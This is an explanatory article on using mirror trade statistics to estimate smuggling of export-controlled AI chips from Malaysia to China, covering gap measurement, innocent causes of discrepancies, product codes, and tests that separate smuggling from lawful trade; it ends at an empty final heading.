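# Mirror trade statistics as a way to estimate AI chip smuggling to China

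## How two countries record the same shipment

Mirror trade statistics are two countries' records of the same trade flow. For example, Malaysia publishes how much computer equipment it exported to China, and China publishes how much it imported from Malaysia. The two figures should roughly agree. If they don't, the difference may come from bookkeeping or from trade hidden from one of the customs services. Economists have compared such records for more than twenty years to study tax evasion and smuggling. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and researchers and journalists have used customs records to look for chips that reach China anyway. The research group Epoch AI published a comparison of Malaysian and Chinese records in November 2026.

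### One shipment, two declarations

In a hypothetical shipment, a trader in Malaysia sells ten AI servers, assembled in Taiwan, to a buyer in Shenzhen for $3 million. Before the servers leave, the trader files an export declaration with Malaysian customs, giving their product code, quantity, value and destination country. The product code, or HS code, comes from the Harmonized System for classifying goods. Almost all customs offices use the same first six digits, and each country adds its own digits after them. The trader declares a value of $3 million, which is the "free on board" (FOB) value, or what the goods are worth as they leave the country. Malaysia's statisticians add that sum to the month's exports to China. Those exports include re-exports like this one, which are foreign goods that entered the country and left it without substantial change.

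When the servers arrive, the buyer files an import declaration with Chinese customs. The value on this form normally includes insurance and freight (CIF), which brings it to, say, $3.06 million. The form also has fields for two countries. The country of origin is where a manufacturer made or last substantially transformed the goods, here Taiwan. The country of consignment is the one that dispatched them to the importer, here Malaysia. The servers count as imports from Malaysia only if a statistician uses the country of consignment.

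Suppose the statistician uses consignment. Let M be the importer's recorded value and X the exporter's, for one product code, one pair of countries and one period. The gap is

G = M − X

In the example it is $60,000, all of it freight and insurance. To take those out, one divides the import value by 1 + c, where c is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the FOB value:

corrected gap = M/(1 + c) − X

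With c at 2 percent, the corrected gap is zero. Changing c has a larger dollar effect as the trade grows. On $10 billion of recorded imports, raising c from 2 to 5 percent lowers the corrected gap by about $280 million.

Economists often prefer the log ratio, ln(M/X), which is zero when the records agree and positive when the importer records more. It does not depend on the size of the trade, so it can be compared across products or countries. Freight adds ln(1 + c) to the log ratio, but if c is about the same for every product, this term largely cancels when products are compared.

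Suppose the trader tells Malaysian customs that the servers are going to Thailand, while the buyer in Shenzhen declares them truthfully. X falls to zero and the corrected gap becomes $3 million, which is exactly the hidden trade. The log ratio is undefined in this case because it would require dividing by zero. The method depends on one end being more honest than the other. If the buyer hides the servers too, both records are empty and the gap is zero. If only the buyer hides them, the gap is negative. At best, G measures concealment at the exporting end minus concealment at the importing end.

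### Why honest records differ

In 2010 China recorded $50.4 billion of imports from Malaysia, and Malaysia recorded $25.1 billion of exports to China. *Asymmetry Analysis of International Merchandise Trade Statistics for Malaysia*, a paper by Wan Hasan, Ahmad Zuhkhori and colleagues at Malaysia's statistics department, reports these figures and calls such discrepancies "the norm rather than the exception". The figures cover all goods and predate the first AI chip controls by twelve years. One convention, cited in the Asia-Pacific study *Bilateral Trade Asymmetries*, counts a discrepancy of up to 20 percent as small; this one was 101 percent of the Malaysian figure. Anyone who finds a large gap between the two countries' figures today has to account for the one that existed before the controls.

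Two countries' records can also agree on total trade but disagree on a single product. Malaysia's and Viet Nam's figures for total Malaysian exports to Viet Nam differed by less than 4 percent in 2010, but Wan Hasan and colleagues found a discrepancy of 192 percent for processors and controllers. Their measure reaches its maximum of 200 percent when one country has recorded nothing.

Freight and insurance are the easiest of the ordinary causes to correct for, as long as one checks whether each record includes them. Canada publishes its imports at FOB value, for example, so dividing a Canadian figure by 1 + c would create a gap where none existed.

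Differences in how countries identify their trading partners cause larger discrepancies. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019), a guide for national statisticians, gives the example of a tractor that a factory in country A sells to a wholesaler in country B, who later sells it to a farmer in country C. B records an export to C. C records an import from A if it goes by country of origin, or from B if it goes by country of consignment. For the ten servers, if China goes by origin, it records the $3.06 million as imports from Taiwan. Malaysia's $3 million export to China then has no matching import, and the gap between Malaysia and China is minus $3 million even though everyone reported truthfully.

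The guide's worked example, Canada's imports from China in 2016, shows how much indirect shipping can matter. Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, while China recorded $27.3 billion of exports to Canada, a gap of $21.3 billion. But $20.7 billion of the Canadian figure was Chinese goods that had arrived through other countries, four-fifths of it through the United States. Removing those goods and making two small corrections, for timing and re-exports, reduced the gap to $0.5 billion. The same correction works less well on single products. It cut the gap for mobile phones from $1,967 million to $687 million, but for video game consoles, where China had recorded more than Canada, it widened the gap from $304 million to $590 million.

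The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) ranks re-exports among the most important and least understood sources of mismatch. They affect the statistics of trading hubs most. In 2010 Singapore recorded $42.0 billion of exports to Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $18.7 billion of imports from Singapore. Singapore counts all goods that leave for Malaysia, wherever they came from, while Malaysia records many of them as imports from the country that made them.

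Goods can sit in free zones and bonded warehouses without having cleared customs, so two countries' records can differ if they count these goods differently. A country using the "general" trade system counts goods that enter or leave these areas, while one using the "special" system leaves out some or all of them. Malaysia and China both use the general system, so the resulting discrepancy between their records should be modest. Discrepancies can also arise from cargo that only changes ships in a country's ports. That country normally leaves the cargo out of its statistics, but if the importer's paperwork names it as the place of dispatch, M rises and X does not.

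Several smaller causes remain:

- Goods that leave in December and arrive in January fall into different years. The UN guide put this at 0.5 percent of Canada's imports from China. Storage in a customs warehouse can stretch the delay to months.
- The two customs services work in different currencies, and declarants sometimes use the wrong exchange rate.
- Some countries withhold figures that would expose a single company's business, so a trade flow can vanish from one side's published tables.
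- Two customs officers, or two traders, can put the same machine under different HS codes. That produces a positive gap on one code and a negative gap on another.
- A middleman in a third country may add a mark-up, and countries set different minimum values below which they do not record trade.

### Tax evasion, antiques and oil

An analyst who cannot remove every innocent cause can still ask whether the gap is larger where people have more reason to cheat. This was the idea of the economists Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, who compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product, and set each difference against the tax that China charged on the product. They chose 1998, a year in which China kept a single tariff schedule throughout, and counted tariff and value-added tax together. After exclusions they had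 1,663 products. Since they were looking for imports that had gone missing, their gap runs in the opposite direction to G, exports over imports:

ln(X/M) = α + β × tax rate + error

The estimate of β was 2.93. One more percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3 percent wider.

Hong Kong's exports of other countries' goods to China were more than five times its exports of its own goods, and Chinese customs seem to have recorded some of them as Hong Kong products, enough to make the average gap negative. But China charged the same tax on a product whichever origin customs recorded, so Fisman and Wei had no reason to expect these errors to rise with the tax rate. Such errors would make their estimate less precise but would not create a link between the tax rate and the gap. They also compared furniture before and after China made its furniture taxes uniform in 1997. In 1996 the average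 gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the most lightly taxed. After the change, the difference fell to about 3 percent.

The closest model for chips is Fisman and Wei's later study of antiques, *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009). Most countries forbid the export of old cultural objects without a permit. Once such an object is abroad, the United States generally admits it without a tariff, but may seize it if the importer lies on the customs form. A smuggler therefore has a strong reason to deceive the exporting country's customs and some reason to be honest with US customs, so US import records can stand in for the true trade.

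For 1996 to 2005, the study compared US imports of antiques more than 100 years old with the exports that 162 countries reported. Many countries reported no exports at all, so Fisman and Wei added one to each value before taking logs: ln(1 + M) − ln(1 + X). This keeps the zeros in the sample but makes the result depend on the unit. For the ten hidden servers, the result is about 15 in dollars and about 8 in thousands of dollars.

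In the data for 2000, the gap had a correlation of 0.52 with a survey-based index of corruption in the exporting country. Careless record-keeping in corrupt countries might have produced the same pattern, so the study repeated the test on toys, and the correlation disappeared. Toys also enter the United States free of tariffs, but nobody needs to smuggle them out of the exporting country. Acciai, Belloni and colleagues have since applied the approach to Italian cultural goods from 1994 to 2023.

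Two limits of the antiques study apply to chips. First, its link between the trade gap and corruption comes from comparing countries with one another. When Fisman and Wei looked only at changes within each country over time, the link was no longer statistically significant, and US treaties against the antiquities trade had no clear effect on the gap either. A chip study that follows Malaysia and China from year to year has to rely on changes over time, where the antiques results were weakest. Second, Fisman and Wei warn against using the gap to estimate the total volume of smuggling, because recorded imports tend to exceed recorded exports for all goods. Even for toys, the average log gap was 0.98, which corresponds to imports of about 2.7 times exports.

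The parallel is also inexact. Because the law restricting the chips is American, a Malaysian trader who deceives Malaysian customs does so mainly for fear that the US government will find out about the shipment, or that Malaysia will act on the information. And China charges value-added tax on imports, which gives the Chinese buyer a motive to understate them that the American buyer of a statue did not have. Understated imports would make the gap between the two countries' records too small.

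In a third case, Chinese customs recorded more than a million barrels a day of crude oil from Malaysia in 2023 and 2024, although Malaysia produces roughly half a million. Much of the excess was Iranian oil, which is under US sanctions. Tankers transferred it from ship to ship in waters off Malaysia, and traders drew up papers that named Malaysia as the source. China's official figures showed no imports from Iran. Relabelling of this kind moves a flow from one country's row in the table to another's, so the gap appears beside the country named on the papers. The oil case was so persuasive because Malaysia's production puts a physical limit on how much Malaysian crude it can sell. Servers have no such limit, and the closest equivalent is the number that Malaysia makes or imports.

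### The US chip rules since 2022

*Diversion* means sending controlled goods to a user or country that the export rules do not allow. Whether a gap between two countries' records points to diversion depends on the rules in force when the goods moved, and those rules have changed often.

- October 2022: The first controls on exports to China of advanced computing chips, and of computers that contain them, date from 7 October, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. The Bureau is the arm of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports.
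- October 2023: The Bureau kept the China-wide licence requirement and closed loopholes, with effect from 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The requirement also follows Chinese companies abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau confirmed this for their foreign subsidiaries on 31 May 2026.
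- April 2025: The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to fit within the 2023 limits. In July it reversed course, and Nvidia announced that it would resume sales.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now judge applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, where they had previously presumed a refusal.
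- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also restricts chips for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

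The policy allowing H200 sales to China covers only exports from the United States, after an American laboratory has tested the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security still presumes it will deny licences for re-exports from a third country. An H200 sold lawfully under this policy should therefore appear in Chinese customs data with the United States as its country of consignment, and the policy cannot explain one that arrives from Malaysia.

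On the day the November rule took effect, Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, said that local authorities would review whether traders had re-exported chips that entered or passed through the country, and whether they had complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Almost all the trade records now available are from before that date. At that time, most Malaysian buyers without a Chinese parent company could receive a controlled chip without a US licence, but nobody could lawfully send it on to China without one.

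## Choosing the product codes and the route

The US rules cover chips based on their performance, but customs codes sort goods by type, such as computers, computer parts or integrated circuits. No HS code is specific to AI chips. An analyst therefore has to choose codes that probably contain the chips, and then a route that smugglers probably use. Either choice can create or hide a gap between reported exports and imports.

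### Four candidate codes

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU can cross a border as a bare chip, on a circuit board or inside a finished server, and its product code depends on the form. The boards and servers fall under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) used these codes to measure trade in AI hardware for the US Federal Reserve in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. The same codes appear in *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's guidance on a 25 percent tariff that the United States put on certain AI chips in January 2026.

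Nvidia publishes the codes it applies to each part number but does not guarantee that they are correct. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia puts its DGX and HGX servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30. De Soyres and colleagues place the HGX baseboard, which holds the AI chips inside a server, under 8471.80. The fourth candidate, 8542.31, is for bare processors. Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, a copy of US Census Bureau data, gives its wording.

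| HS code | Tariff description (shortened) | AI hardware | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units other than those of 8471.41 or 8471.49 | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without a screen |
| 8471.80 | Other units of automatic data processing machines | HGX baseboards | Other add-on units for computers |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of the machines of heading 8471 | Accelerator cards | Gaming cards, motherboards, memory modules |
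| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare GPUs | Processors for phones, laptops and cars |

The code for bare processors, 8542.31, probably misses most GPUs. The United States has a ten-digit line for GPUs within that code, but de Soyres and colleagues found that US imports on that line were far below what Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest. They think most GPUs probably arrive on cards or in servers. The US tariff on AI chips also leaves out 8542.31.

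Even the other three codes were too broad for the tariff, so the customs guidance adds limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The extra duty doesn't apply to goods in the same codes that fall outside those limits. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* reports that the White House described the tariff as applying to two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Trade statistics from Malaysia and China don't separate goods by these limits, so a gaming card worth a few hundred dollars and an accelerator worth tens of thousands can both be counted under 8473.30.

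### Narrow and broad choices

Using 8471.50 alone excludes most computer parts, but misses chips declared as something else. Malaysian customs has seized AI servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), and as "electric components", according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Using the whole of heading 8471 brings in laptops (8471.30). Even the three-code set covered more than $272 billion of world trade in the first half of 2025, much of it ordinary equipment.

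Honest traders also disagree about codes, and trade between Taiwan and the United States shows how much this can matter. The table shows totals of monthly figures for January to July 2025 from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*.

| HS code | US imports from Taiwan ($ billion) | Taiwan's exports to the US ($ billion) | Gap ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
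| 8471.50 | 27.6 | 19.1 | +8.5 |
| 8471.80 | 8.8 | 32.7 | −23.9 |
| 8473.30 | 23.0 | 9.6 | +13.4 |
| All three | 59.4 | 61.5 | −2.1 |

The U.S. and Taiwanese totals differ by about 3 percent, but on code 8473.30 alone the United States recorded more than twice what Taiwan did. An analyst who looked only at that code would find $13.4 billion of apparently hidden trade, even though the chip controls give traders no reason to hide anything on this route.

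It therefore helps to compute the gap for each code and for the three together. If a gap on one code disappears in the total, the two customs services have probably classified the same goods differently. The total is still unreliable over short periods. The United States recorded 38 percent more than Taiwan in January and 28 percent less in February. Classification can also change abruptly. Taiwan's exports under 8473.30 rose from $1.0 billion in June to $4.8 billion in July, while the US figure for the same code fell slightly. An analyst who follows only one code over time could mistake such a change for the start or end of a smuggling operation.

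### The surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

Product codes alone do not narrow the search enough. China and Hong Kong together imported about $98 billion of goods under the three codes in 2024, most of them unrelated to smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. A gap of that size would be hard to see in China's total imports, so the analyst has to choose a country first.

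One way to choose the route is to look for a country whose purchases rose sharply after the controls tightened. Taiwan's export data are useful for this because Taiwan assembles many of the world's AI servers and publishes its exports by destination. A seller in Taiwan who ships to a lawful buyer in Malaysia also has little reason to misreport the shipment, even if the buyer later sends the goods to China. Nvidia's accounts are less useful because the company reports revenue by the customer's billing location rather than the shipping destination.

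In April 2025 the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out on X that Taiwan's exports of likely AI chips to Malaysia were surging. They reached $1.87 billion in March, up from $402 million a year earlier. World imports under the three codes rose by 86 percent over the same twelve months, so the global AI boom explains only part of the growth. In May another X user, @kakashiii111, posted Taiwan's figures for April. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported a record $2.74 billion for the month and $6.45 billion for January to April, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

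Press reports called these goods "GPUs", but the codes are not enough to establish that. TrendForce also compared Malaysia's imports for February to April, $5.33 billion, with the $43 billion of revenue that Nvidia expected for the quarter. The result, about 12 percent, is not Malaysia's share of Nvidia's sales, because the customs value of a server includes memory, casing and the assembler's margin, and some of the goods may have contained no Nvidia chips.

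The reports also disagree about March. Tom's Hardware first gave $1.87 billion. Its later article, *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025), relied on @kakashiii111 and gave $1.96 billion. TrendForce gave $2.40 billion, although its own February-to-April total implies $1.96 billion.

Different codes may explain the two lower figures. Heim's post referred to "HS84718", which corresponds to 8471.80, while the article about it described all of heading 8471, including laptops. The March 2023 figure was $3.4 million. That seems too low for every computer Taiwan sent to Malaysia in a month and fits the narrower code better. The growth rate quoted from @kakashiii111's series implies roughly $56 million for that month, so that series probably covers more products.

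The $2.40 billion figure is harder to explain. A broader set of codes should also have made TrendForce's figure for March 2024 higher than Tom's Hardware's, but it was lower, at $161 million against $402 million. A revision to the March 2025 data would not have changed the 2024 figure. The $2.40 billion also does not match another month in @kakashiii111's series, which has $1.12 billion for January and $627 million for February. TrendForce may have used codes that only partly overlap with those the others used, but this is a guess. The lower figures are safer to use, and the reported $6.45 billion total depends on $1.96 billion for March.

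### What the surge cannot show

The Taiwanese series covers the first leg of a possible smuggling route. It comes from only one country's records, so there is no M to compare with X and no gap to calculate. It also doesn't show whether a server later left Malaysia. It is mainly useful for checking supply, like the production figures in the oil case. Malaysia bought about $11.3 billion from Taiwan between January 2024 and April 2025, about three times the $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia that China recorded over the two full years. Malaysia therefore had enough hardware to supply the Chinese figure, but these totals don't show whether it sent that hardware to China.

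The timing is ambiguous too. Tom's Hardware noted that exports to Malaysia took off in December 2023, just after the United States tightened its controls, as one would expect if buyers were rerouting chips meant for China. But in spring 2025 buyers had another reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation due to take effect on 15 May, would have limited chip sales to many countries, including Malaysia. The Commerce Department dropped the rule just before the deadline. Heim suggested a rush to beat the rule, or processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere, as possible explanations.

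US officials were already suspicious and had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, Fortune (2025) reported that March. But Malaysia was also building data centres very quickly. It had attracted more than $25 billion of investment in them over the previous 18 months, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Data-centre investment reached RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, up from RM1.25 billion in 2021, and made up 43.9 percent of all approved investment (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

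People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity goes to the Chinese market. A Chinese company that rents servers in Malaysia can use the chips without moving them to China. Epoch AI noted that US controls generally permitted this, subject to restrictions on certain uses and customers, but the November 2026 rule has since narrowed the permission. A server for a Chinese tenant in Malaysia looks the same in Taiwan's export records as one that a smuggler will send on to Shenzhen.

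The data centres could have absorbed the whole surge. If an AI server costs $300,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, $6.45 billion buys 21,500 servers, which need about 215 megawatts before cooling, less than a sixth of the data centres' 1.4 gigawatts. That capacity figure dates from November 2026, and the sites open in spring 2025 had less, so some servers may have been stored in warehouses first. Even so, the surge can be explained without diversion.

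Malaysian paperwork is of limited help in telling the two cases apart. Teoh reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. Malaysia has required permits for US AI chips leaving the country only since July 2025, after the surge.

### Matching goods into and out of a hub

A third technique uses the hub's own records of both imports and exports. Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Exports in Disguise* to study Chinese goods that reached the United States through Vietnam during the trade war of 2018–19. They looked for the same eight-digit product entering Vietnam from China and leaving for the United States within the same quarter. They repeated the search at the level of the country, the province and the individual firm.

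The US Commerce Department adapted the method in 2026 to look for tariff evasion. It used Panjiva, a commercial database of individual shipments, and counted a product as transshipped only if the same local region had imported it from China and exported it to the United States in the same quarter. According to the White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), this produced an estimate of $67 billion in transshipped goods through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025. The department's cruder benchmark was the $109 billion fall in US imports from China across 459 product categories where imports from elsewhere rose. The White House acknowledges that some of this shift to other suppliers was legitimate.

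For chips, an analyst could look for servers that enter a Malaysian state from Taiwan and leave the same state for China in the same quarter. If the state imports $100 million of servers from Taiwan and exports $40 million to China, the match can be at most $40 million. Both legs appear in Malaysia's records under the same tariff schedule, which avoids much of the disagreement seen between Taiwanese and US records.

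However, a match does not prove that the same goods passed through. One company in the state may import servers for a data centre while another assembles and exports its own. The estimate also depends heavily on how strictly one matches imports to exports. Iyoha and colleagues found that 16.5 percent of Vietnam's exports to the United States looked rerouted at the product level, but only 1.7 percent at the firm level. The firm-level figure can be too low because it misses goods that an importer sells to a separate exporter. The Commerce Department's regional matching is stricter than a national comparison but could still count a good deal of unrelated trade.

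The bigger difficulty with chips is that smugglers hide the destination of the goods, whereas tariff evaders hide the origin. A tariff evader in Vietnam wants the goods to enter the United States openly as Vietnamese products, so Vietnam's records show the export to the United States. A chip smuggler in Malaysia has reason to keep China off the export declaration. If the trader in the earlier example declares that the ten servers are bound for Thailand, a search for exports to China will miss them. The search has to cover exports to every destination and check whether each one recorded the goods arriving. The ten servers would then appear as a $3 million export to Thailand with no matching Thai import.

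## Measuring the gap and testing whether it is smuggling

China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz found this gap "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Juniewicz is right to be cautious, because several kinds of lawful trade would also make China's figure larger than Malaysia's.

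### The size of the gap

The gap is 3.8 − 0.6 = $3.2 billion, and China's figure is about 6.3 times Malaysia's. Since both figures are rounded, the gap could be anywhere from $3.1 billion to $3.3 billion and the ratio from 5.8 to 7.0. Freight and insurance explain little of it. Even if they added 10 percent to the value of the servers, which is a generous allowance, the corrected gap would be

3.8/1.10 − 0.6 ≈ $2.85 billion

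To close the gap completely, freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers themselves.

A large gap is weak evidence of smuggling. The server discrepancy is 145 percent, but the same measure gave 192 percent for Malaysia's processor exports to Viet Nam in 2010, before there were any AI chip controls. An argument that the gap reflects smuggling therefore has to rely on its direction, its timing and the failure of other explanations.

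### Why smuggling would make China's figure larger

A seller in Malaysia has reason to leave China off the export declaration, because sending controlled chips to China without a licence breaks US law. The buyer has less to fear at home, because selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes. If the seller hides the shipment and the buyer declares it, China will record more imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records in exports to China. Fisman and Wei relied on the same asymmetry in their study of antiques.

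Some Chinese owners have been open about their hardware. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes two companies that used restricted Nvidia equipment in a Shanghai data centre to raise money. One offered a rack of GB300 chips as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the filing gave a serial number. The other described a GB200 server when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency.

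But a loan filing may not match the customs declaration. A borrower wants the collateral to look valuable, while an importer who pays value-added tax wants the goods to look cheap. Other buyers have been more discreet. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips bundled inside much larger contracts. And after the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of that chip, which gave some buyers a reason to deceive Chinese customs too. All of this would make the recorded gap smaller than the hidden trade, but it would not produce a gap where nobody was hiding anything.

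### Before Malaysia required permits

The argument about motives is weaker for the first 18 of the 24 months because, until July 2025, a trader could name China on a Malaysian export declaration without breaking a Malaysian permit rule.

US law still gave traders a reason to hide. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, they allegedly diverted servers to China in 2024 and 2025 through Taiwan and intermediaries in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, using faked documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Epoch AI reports that the indictment puts the value of servers that reached China in April and May 2025 alone at $510 million. Those months were before the permit rule. But someone could use dummy equipment to fool Supermicro's auditors and still fill in the Malaysian customs form correctly.

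A better reason to lie on the export form is that outsiders can sometimes read it. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an investigative group, searched export trade data and found six shipments of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060, on their way to two Chinese companies. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. A trader who declares such a shipment honestly risks appearing in a report like these. But some traders evidently took that risk, so we can't assume that every smuggler falsified the form.

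The pressure grew in March 2025, when the US asked Malaysia to monitor Nvidia shipments. Fortune reported that Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said he had formed a task force to tighten the rules and that Washington wanted to be sure servers did not "suddenly move to another ship". From then on, traders had more reason to expect Malaysian officials to check their declarations or pass them on.

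So traders had motives to hide throughout the two years, but these were weaker in 2024 than in late 2025. Splitting the gap by month would help. If most of it dates from 2024, the smuggling explanation depends on traders having lied to Malaysian customs mainly because they feared the United States.

### Servers made in Malaysia

Suppose a factory in Malaysia builds ordinary servers and sells them to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells them to Shenzhen. If China records imports by country of origin, this legitimate trade produces a positive gap between Malaysia and China, because Malaysia records the export under Hong Kong. The same could happen with a distributor in Singapore.

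China's published import statistics generally record goods by country of origin. If the $3.8 billion follows that convention, the smuggling explanation also has a problem, because servers from Taiwan should count as imports from Taiwan even if they were smuggled through Malaysia. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had shipped the server found in Shanghai to Malaysia. If Gigabyte built it in Taiwan and the importer declared its origin correctly, it would not add to China's recorded imports from Malaysia.

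If the Chinese figure goes by country of origin, smuggled Taiwanese servers would appear in Malaysia's row only if someone declared them as Malaysian, as traders did with Iranian oil, or a Malaysian workshop changed them enough to give them a new origin. Both are possible, but they are extra assumptions that the smuggling explanation does not need if the figure goes by country of consignment. On that basis, though, the servers that went through the Hong Kong distributor would count as imports from Hong Kong and drop out of the comparison with Malaysia. An analyst who can obtain the Chinese data on both bases should compare them first.

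If only the origin figures are available, the next check is to add Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore to its exports to China. These routes could explain the whole gap only if Malaysia recorded roughly $3 billion of server exports to the two hubs. If it recorded much less, they can't be the main explanation.

If Malaysia recorded enough exports to Hong Kong to close the gap, the result is harder to interpret. Hong Kong and Singapore keep some of the servers they import, and some of those they pass on may be smuggled. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one says it has bought chips from Malaysia. If adding those exports closes the gap, it would therefore show that Malaysian customs recorded the goods leaving, but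 not that the trade was lawful.

### Transit cargo

Servers that only change planes in Kuala Lumpur on their way to Shenzhen could also raise China's figure without raising Malaysia's. Unlike the previous explanation, this one works best if the Chinese data record the country of consignment.

Two checks can help distinguish smuggling from ordinary transit. First, if an exporter in Taiwan openly sent the servers to China through Kuala Lumpur, Taiwan should have recorded China as the destination. A Taiwanese record that lists Malaysia suggests that the exporter either expected the servers to stay there or did not know where they were going next. Second, an analyst can look for a similar gap in other valuable goods that are flown through the same airport but that nobody needs to smuggle, because ordinary transit should affect those too.

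Goods in transit can also be smuggled. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. According to The Straits Times, an official said the paperwork listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions. In October, customs found another 30 servers in the airport's free trade zone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Malaysia's permit rule applies to transit and transshipment as well as exports, as The Yeshiva World's *Malaysia Seizes Servers With Advanced AI Chips Suspected Of Violating Export Controls* (2026) notes. So since July 2025, a shipment can be missing from Malaysia's trade statistics for an ordinary statistical reason and still be illegal.

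### Different codes on each side

Malaysian customs may have recorded some of the goods as computer parts while Chinese customs recorded them as servers. If so, including parts in the comparison should eliminate most of the gap, as it did for trade between Taiwan and the United States.

The comparison may have to go beyond computers and their parts, because the servers seized in October were labeled "electric components", which could put them in another chapter of the tariff. But each added code brings in more discrepancies unrelated to AI chips. With enough codes, an unrelated negative gap could cancel out a gap of $3 billion. It is safer to add the codes one at a time and look for one on which Malaysia recorded too much.

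Quantities and weights are also useful where both countries publish them. If Malaysia's exports of "parts" to China are unusually valuable for their weight, some of them may be servers. If a smuggler understates the value, the weights in the two records may agree even though the dollar values do not.

### Lawful H20 servers

Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US licence requirement of April 2025. For most of that time, selling them to China didn't require a US licence. If a fifth of these chips had arrived from Malaysia, that fifth would account for nearly all of the $3.8 billion.

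Lawful H20 servers could explain why China imported so much from Malaysia, but not why Malaysia recorded so few exports to China. A trader with a lawful H20 server had no obvious reason to hide it, and an honest declaration would have raised both countries' figures. The H20 can account for the gap only if something else contributed, such as shipment through Hong Kong or the two countries using different customs codes for the same servers.

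The timing of imports is one test of whether the gap reflects smuggling. If lawful H20 servers made up most of the imports, China's figure should have dropped soon after the April 2025 licence requirement, allowing a few weeks for deliveries. Smuggling should have risen, because the requirement made controlled chips scarcer. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July, a figure that Epoch AI uses in its own estimate.

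May and June 2025 are especially informative because lawful H20 imports should have largely stopped by then and Malaysia had not yet introduced its permit rule. A large gap in those two months would be hard to explain by lawful H20 imports, and would also suggest that traders were hiding exports before they had a reason to under Malaysian law. July is much harder to interpret because the United States reversed its H20 policy in the same month that Malaysia began to require permits.

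### Comparison goods and rule changes

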